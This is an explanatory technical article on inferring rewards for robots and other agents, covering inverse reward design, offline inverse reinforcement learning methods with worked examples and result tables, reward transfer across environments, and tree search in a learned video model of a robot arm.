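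The robot also has to plan cautiously, because averaging over its beliefs would discard the uncertainty. The average value of lava in this example is 0, so a robot maximising expected reward would cross one square of lava to save four steps with a reward of −1 each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights and score each step by the least favourable weights in the sample. The lava then counts as −10, and the robot takes the detour.

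In worst-case planning, adding a constant to a feature can change which option looks safest, so the choice of zero point matters. The researchers got the best results by setting it to the average features of the robot's behaviour in training, which makes the robot cautious about departing from that behaviour.

Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward function the designer could have written. One approximation uses only a sample of these reward functions. Another turns the problem into maximum-entropy IRL. The robot computes how it would behave with the designed reward in the training environment, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations and infers the weights from them.

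### The lava test

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in grid worlds by counting how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while lava covered 5% of the test maps. In the simplest version, the robot had a feature for lava but no reason to trust its weight. Robots that literally followed the designed reward often drove through the lava, while robots that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it.

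In another version, two sensors always gave matching readings in training, but one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The designed reward could rely on either sensor without changing the robot's behaviour in training, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors registered as one.

A harder version had no lava feature. The robot received 50 numbers describing each square, and the designer fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and the target. Inverse reward design worked nearly as well as before. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target, which misled the robot that followed the designed reward literally. Inverse reward design did worse because its inference had to plan with these labels, which are not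 a linear function of the 50 numbers.

This caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest having the robot ask the designer about unfamiliar things. The method also needs features that can express the true goal, and its repeated planning would take a lot of computation in a complex environment.

Applying the method to reward code from RF-Agent would raise a further difficulty, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects a nearly optimal robot. RF-Agent's search fits the code to PPO, so the code may produce the intended behaviour only with PPO, and a perfect planner using it might behave quite differently. The inference would therefore have to use the behaviour of the policy that PPO learned.

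Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, because many experts wrote rewards that were correct in some layouts and wrong in others. But inverse reward design assumes that designers' mistakes are random and that the designed reward works well in training. Another participant in their study gave the agent a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty and a negative one for being thirsty but not hungry. The best policy under this reward was to keep drinking, and a robot using inverse reward design would conclude that the participant wanted this.

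## Inferring a reward from recordings, without a simulator

RF-Agent trains hundreds of policies in simulation, and Kurzer and colleagues ran tree searches in simulated traffic for every update to their drivers' reward. But a hospital may have only records of what its doctors observed and prescribed, and it can't go back and give a patient a different drug to see what would have happened. Offline IRL infers a reward from a fixed set of recordings, without further access to the expert or the environment. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives clinical decisions and autonomous driving as examples, because trial and error would be too dangerous in both.

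### What recordings leave out

Maximum-entropy IRL compares the expert's trajectories with those the learner would produce under the current reward, but recordings contain only the expert's. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) point out that ordinary IRL assumes the learner can run its own policy as often as it needs. A language model that only writes text can do this without a separate simulator, but a hospital cannot try out treatments this way.

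Recordings also show only what followed from the actions people took. If doctors gave an antibiotic to every patient with a certain infection, their records can't show how those patients would have fared without it, no matter how many years the records cover.

Copying the doctors' actions avoids this problem only until the copied policy makes a mistake. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes how small errors lead a copied policy into situations the expert rarely met, where it makes larger errors. This is another form of covariate shift. If each decision has a 1% chance of leading somewhere unfamiliar, a run of 100 decisions has a 63% chance of doing so at least once.

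DAgger runs the learner, collects the expert's choice of action for each state the learner reached, and retrains the learner on those choices. In a racing game, learners trained this way failed fewer laps than learners that only copied recordings. But DAgger needs live runs and an available expert, so an offline learner can't use it.

The learner can instead fit a model to the recordings and use it as a simulator. But a planner picks the action with the highest predicted value, and that prediction is often highest because the model overestimates the action. Suppose a driver's recordings cover one road, which is worth 3 under the current reward. The model predicts 5 for a road the driver never took, but that road has a flooded bridge and is actually worth −10. The planner takes it and scores 13 less than the driver.

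This can happen even if the model's guesses are right on average. Suppose ten unrecorded roads are each worth 2, and the guesses have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest guess will average about 5.1 and will be above 3 about 97% of the time, so the planner will nearly always leave a road worth 3 for one worth 2.

The same error can distort the inferred reward, as a wrong traffic model could for merging drivers. If the model wrongly treats a road over a bridge as fast and the driver never uses it, the learner may conclude that the driver dislikes bridges. In the foraging experiments, the reward could adapt to a wrong model because the bird kept counting worms, but an offline learner gets no such feedback.

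### Penalising uncertain predictions

Zeng and colleagues proposed a method called Offline ML-IRL that penalises the learner for relying on uncertain predictions. It first fits a model to every recorded transition, including those from people or robots much less skilled than the expert. It then plans in the model with the reward

r(s, a) + U(s, a)

where U is a penalty that becomes more negative as the model becomes less certain. In the experiments, several neural networks each predicted the next state and how widely it might vary. U was minus the largest of these predicted spreads.

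The method alternates between improving the policy slightly and updating the reward. For each reward update, it takes one expert trajectory and uses the model to simulate one from the learner's current policy. It then changes the reward weights to favour the expert's trajectory over the simulated one. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this is the maximum-entropy update with the learner's trajectories taken from the model.

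A penalty of 4 would lower the unrecorded road's value from 5 to 1, and the planner would stay on the recorded road. A penalty of only 1 would lower it to 4, and the planner would still head for the flooded bridge. The method therefore relies on the penalty being large where the model is badly wrong. It may be too small there, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction with high confidence.

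Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots. They used 5,000 expert demonstrations and fitted the model to a separate set of recordings. These recordings came from a moderately skilled policy ("medium"), the training history of such a policy ("replay"), or a mixture of medium and expert behaviour ("mixed"). The table gives each method's average return as a percentage of the expert's.

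| Robot | Copying the expert | Offline ML-IRL, medium | Offline ML-IRL, replay | Offline ML-IRL, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 80 | 70 | 87 | 95 |
| HalfCheetah | 37 | 63 | 76 | 92 |
| Walker2d | 43 | 74 | 74 | 78 |

The method did best with the mixed recordings, which cover the expert's behaviour most fully. With the medium recordings, it did worse on Hopper than all three rival methods, which reached 80% to 88%. The researchers also used a reward learned from the mixed recordings to label the replay recordings, then trained a new policy on the labelled data. This policy did about as well as one trained with a reward inferred directly from the replay recordings. The robot's physics stayed the same, so this test does not show whether the reward would work in a different environment.

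### Lowering the value of unrecorded actions

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, removed both the model and the separate policy. The method estimates the value Q of each action directly from recorded transitions and deliberately lowers the values of actions that the recordings do not contain. At each recorded state, it adds this penalty to the usual estimation error:

α × [log Σ exp(Q(s, b)) − Q(s, a)]

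Here a is the recorded action, the sum runs over all actions b, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the recorded road has a value of 3 and the other road has a value of 5, the penalty is about 2.13α. Reducing the penalty raises the recorded road's value and lowers the other road's, both at a rate of 0.88α. The method does not need to predict where the other road leads.

The reward then has to match these values. BiCQL-ML fits it by regression to

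Q(s, a) − γ × log Σ exp(Q(s′, b))

which is the value of the action minus the discounted value of the next state. The two steps alternate until the reward stops changing.

If Q already agreed exactly with the current reward, this regression would return the same reward, so the penalty drives the learning. The penalty raises the values of all recorded actions, including those of careless drivers when the data mixes them with experts.

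Park proved that the procedure converges if the two steps together always shrink a change in the reward. This is a strong condition when γ is close to 1, because a small change in the reward can then change the values a great deal. The proof that the expert is optimal under the learned reward also assumes that the demonstrations determine the reward uniquely, which rules out the ambiguity that makes IRL difficult.

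Park compared BiCQL-ML with copying and two other imitation methods, DAC and ValueDICE, on four simulated robots, using either one or ten expert trajectories. With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML did best on three robots, while ValueDICE did slightly better on HalfCheetah. With ten, BiCQL-ML matched or beat the others on all four, and ValueDICE came close on HalfCheetah and Hopper. Park reported these results only as learning curves and did not include Offline ML-IRL in the comparison. Although the rewards were learned offline, Park tested whether they were useful by training a policy with each one in the simulator.

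### Classification and regression

A simpler approach is available if the expert chooses by the softmax rule. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The feasible rewards then have the same form as for an optimal expert, with log π(a|s) in place of −ζ(s, a):

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × average V(s′)

V can again be any function of the state. Setting it to zero gives r = log π, so a program that predicts the expert's actions already provides a reward that fits the recordings. To choose among the candidate rewards, the designer has to add a fact that isn't in the recordings.

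Suppose a doctor treats a certain illness at 80% of visits and waits at the other 20%. Treatment cures the patient and ends the case, while waiting leaves the patient ill until the next visit. Let the discount factor γ be 0.5, and let V be the value of the state in which the patient is ill. If the designer knows that waiting has a reward of 0, then ln 0.2 + V − 0.5V = 0. Since ln 0.2 is −1.61, V is 3.22. The reward for treatment is then ln 0.8 + V, which is −0.22 + 3.22, or 3.0. If waiting instead has a reward of −1, the same calculation gives treatment a reward of 1.0, and these rewards fit the doctor's behaviour exactly, as the first pair does.

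*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) turns this calculation into a general method, GenPQR. The designer states the average reward g(s) in each state for some chosen mix of actions, μ. In the example, the mix was "always wait" and g was 0. A classifier estimates log π, and repeated regressions on the recordings solve

Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ × average Q(s′, b)

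where the average is over next states and over actions b drawn from μ. The reward is Q(s, a), minus the average of Q over μ in the same state, plus g(s). For the doctor, Q is −3.2 for waiting and −0.2 for treating, and the difference gives the same reward of 3.0.

Economists have long used the same model of choice. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) proves that this model is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL and traces the methods for estimating it to John Rust's 1987 work. Rust's model of when to replace bus engines also fixed the reward of one action at zero.

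The researchers compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that requires knowing the reward for one action and learns partly from the occasions when the expert took that action. They used artificial data with a known true reward and averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Recorded trajectories | Share of choices that were the known action | DeepPQR's squared error | GenPQR's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
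| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The gap widened when the expert had more actions to choose from. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error was above 4 and GenPQR's was below 0.5, because GenPQR learns from all recorded transitions.

In another test, with 20 actions, the researchers obtained g from separate records that showed outcomes but not actions. A hospital might have such records if it knew how patients fared but not which treatment each received. Adding 5,000 of these trajectories reduced the error from 0.44 to 0.21, but adding 100 made no clear difference.

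The artificial expert in these tests followed the softmax rule, which is the method's main assumption, but real doctors may not. The method also needs the designer's added fact to be true and the expert to take every action at least occasionally. If the known action makes up only 1% of choices in some state, the error bound is at least ten times what it would be if the expert always took that action.

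### Starting from the expert's states

A learner with limited access to a simulator can also use recordings to choose where to start. Suppose a route to a hospital has 20 forks with two choices at each, and only one sequence of choices gets there. A learner that starts at the beginning and chooses at random will succeed about once in a million attempts. If it can start at the last fork on the expert's route, it has only two choices to compare. It can then move back one fork at a time, for a total of 40 trials.

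This needs only the local access that Yin and colleagues described, provided that the recordings contain enough information to restore each state. For a car, a position on a map is not enough if speed also matters. Resetting a real robot by hand is slow, and a patient cannot be returned to an earlier state.

The expert's states also have to include the ones a good policy needs. A learner that always starts from the expert's states gets little practice recovering from mistakes the expert never made. Simulations in a learned model can also start from any recorded state, and short ones have less time to drift away from the data, but they can still contain the flooded bridge.

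### How much the data must cover

Zeng and colleagues proved that if the recordings cover the state-action pairs that the expert visits, even if they miss others, the learned reward explains the expert's behaviour almost as well as the best reward in the set could. The effect of a model error on this fit can grow in proportion to γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99.

The theorem is about behaviour, and a wrong reward can still produce the right behaviour. In the road example, the recordings cover the driver's road completely. The learner can make the driver's choice likely by lowering the reward for bridges until the other road seems to be worth less than 3. The policy then matches the driver's behaviour, but the learned reward includes a dislike of bridges that the driver never had.

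Lazzati and Metelli worked out how many recordings their averaged reward needs. When the expert is optimal and always takes the same action in a given state, their formula gives that action a reward of 1 and every other action in that state a reward of 0. In a state the expert never visited, every action gets a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions.

The learner therefore only needs to see each of the expert's states once. If there are 100 of them and a trajectory has at least a 2% chance of passing through each, about 380 trajectories are enough to recover this reward exactly with 95% confidence. (Each trajectory must have at least as many steps as the environment has states.)

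For an expert who follows the softmax rule, the averaged reward is log π, so the learner has to estimate the probability of each action. With five actions, each chosen at least 5% of the time, the guarantee for an error of at most 0.1 requires about 180 million trajectories. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the calculation shows that estimating the probabilities of rare choices is much harder than recording a fixed choice.

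### When the environment changes

A designer who only wants to compare policies can use log π as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. The terms in V then work like potential-based shaping and cannot change which policy is better, but in a new environment they can.

Suppose the doctor moves to a clinic where patients also recover before the next visit if the doctor waits. Either choice now ends the case, so the softmax rule depends only on the immediate rewards. The three reward functions that fitted the first clinic equally well now give different predictions. Rewards of 3.0 for treating and 0 for waiting predict that the doctor will treat 95% of patients, rewards of 1.0 and −1 predict 88%, and log π predicts 80%.

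Lazzati and Metelli ran a more extreme test on a ten-by-ten grid. The expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. The new environment reversed the controls, so "right" moved the agent left. An agent planning with the averaged reward repeated the expert's commands where it could. Repeating them is correct if the expert liked giving the command, but not if the expert wanted to reach a place on the right. The recordings fit both explanations. The method also works only in environments small enough for a table of states.

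Recordings from a second environment can settle such questions. If the doctor treats 95% of patients at the new clinic, only the first pair of rewards fits. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) cite earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. They also study which environments a learner should ask the expert to demonstrate in.

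The loss in a new environment provably has two parts. One shrinks as the expert provides more demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none of the training environments, so more demonstrations in the training environments do not reduce it.

In their experiments, the learner collected 100 trajectories from one or more of ten small artificial environments, and the researchers tested it on 1,000 new ones. The environments differed from one another either evenly or unevenly. The table gives the largest shortfall from the best possible return.

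| What the learner used | Even differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from the most informative environments | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Reward from all ten environments in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Reward from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copied policy from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |

A reward inferred in a single environment transferred worse than copying the expert's actions. The reward carried over to new situations only when the learner saw the expert in several environments, even though such transfer is the usual argument for IRL over copying.

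In a maze task, the learner often asked for demonstrations in mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which revealed that all the ordinary squares were equally good. An offline learner can't request demonstrations, but a designer can look for recordings from environments that work differently. The researchers assumed that the learner knew how each environment worked, which an offline learner would also have to estimate.

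### Tree search in a learned video model

An agent that plans by tree search needs a model as well as a reward. DeepMind's MuZero (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) searched inside a learned model of board games and Atari games. It kept playing new games, so when the search relied on an error in the model, the real result became training data. *WorldPlanner* (Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro et al., 2025) used tree search in a model trained on a fixed set of recordings from a real robot arm.

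A person steered the arm for about four hours, pushing objects around with no particular goal. One neural network learned to predict the next camera image from recent images and the arm's movements. Another learned to imitate the person's steering, so that it could propose short movements.

Each node of the search tree is a predicted scene, and each branch is a short movement proposed by the second network. The planner chooses branches with the UCT formula. From a new node, it simulates several longer runs and scores the node by the highest total reward reached at any point in any run.

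Using the highest total makes the search vulnerable to errors in the model, because one falsely predicted success can give a node a high score. The planner reduces this risk by returning only plans it has visited a minimum number of times. The proposed movements also resemble those in the recordings, which keeps the search in situations the video model has seen. Khorrambakht and colleagues say this restriction reduces false predictions, but do not report how the planner performed without it.

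They tried several rewards, including one learned from videos of the robot arm at work. This reward gives a score f to a camera image, based on how far the task seems to have progressed between a start image and a goal image. Training picks two frames, i and j, from the same video and adjusts the scores to make the correct order more likely:

P(i is later than j) = exp(f(i)) / [exp(f(i)) + exp(f(j))]

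If frame i scores 2 and frame j scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that i is later. Training the network requires only the order of the frames, not labels.

In the main test, the arm had to push a T-shaped block to the centre of a board from 100 different starting positions. The researchers compared the planner with two policies that copied fewer than 100 human demonstrations. The planner's reward was learned from videos of the same demonstrations. The table shows how often the block came within a given distance of the target, with its angle off by no more than about 17 degrees.

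| Method | 2.5 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, reward learned from video | 69% | 92% | 97% |
| Tree search, reward based on distance and angle | 52% | 81% | 91% |
| Copying with Diffusion Policy | 49% | 70% | 88% |
| Copying with ACT | 32% | 54% | 60% |

All these trials took place inside the learned video model, so if the planner exploited an error in that model, the false success would count as a real one. The predicted images given to the copied policies may also have differed from what a real camera would have shown.

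The researchers ran plans on the real arm, using a controller that compared the camera image with the planned one and corrected the movement. They showed pictures of runs from three starting positions but gave no success rate. Planning took just under five minutes on average, and each correction took a couple of seconds for 0.4 seconds of movement.

In a task that rewarded similarity to a goal image, the arm had to push a flexible chain into a given shape, and the planned result matched the goal less closely as the problems got longer. The reward learned from video rose steadily over sequences of up to 12.8 seconds, the length of its training clips. Over longer sequences, it still mostly rose, but less evenly.

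The frame-ranking reward can credit useful steps that do not bring the block closer to the target, such as moving the arm round the block to push it from the other side. A reward based on distance gives no credit for these steps, which may explain why it did worse.

However, we can infer little about what the demonstrator cared about from the order of the frames. If one person steers the arm to push the block gently and another makes it push hard enough to damage the motor, both get the same reward as long as the images look the same. A pause or a wrong turn in a demonstration counts as progress because it comes later. The reward also has no natural meaning for a task such as stirring, where later frames look like earlier ones.

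Training on successful demonstrations also gives the network no examples of failure. It learns that the finished task is better than the start, but not whether a broken block is worse than an untouched one. If a planner considers a predicted image of a broken block, the network will still score it, and nothing in the demonstrations makes that score low.
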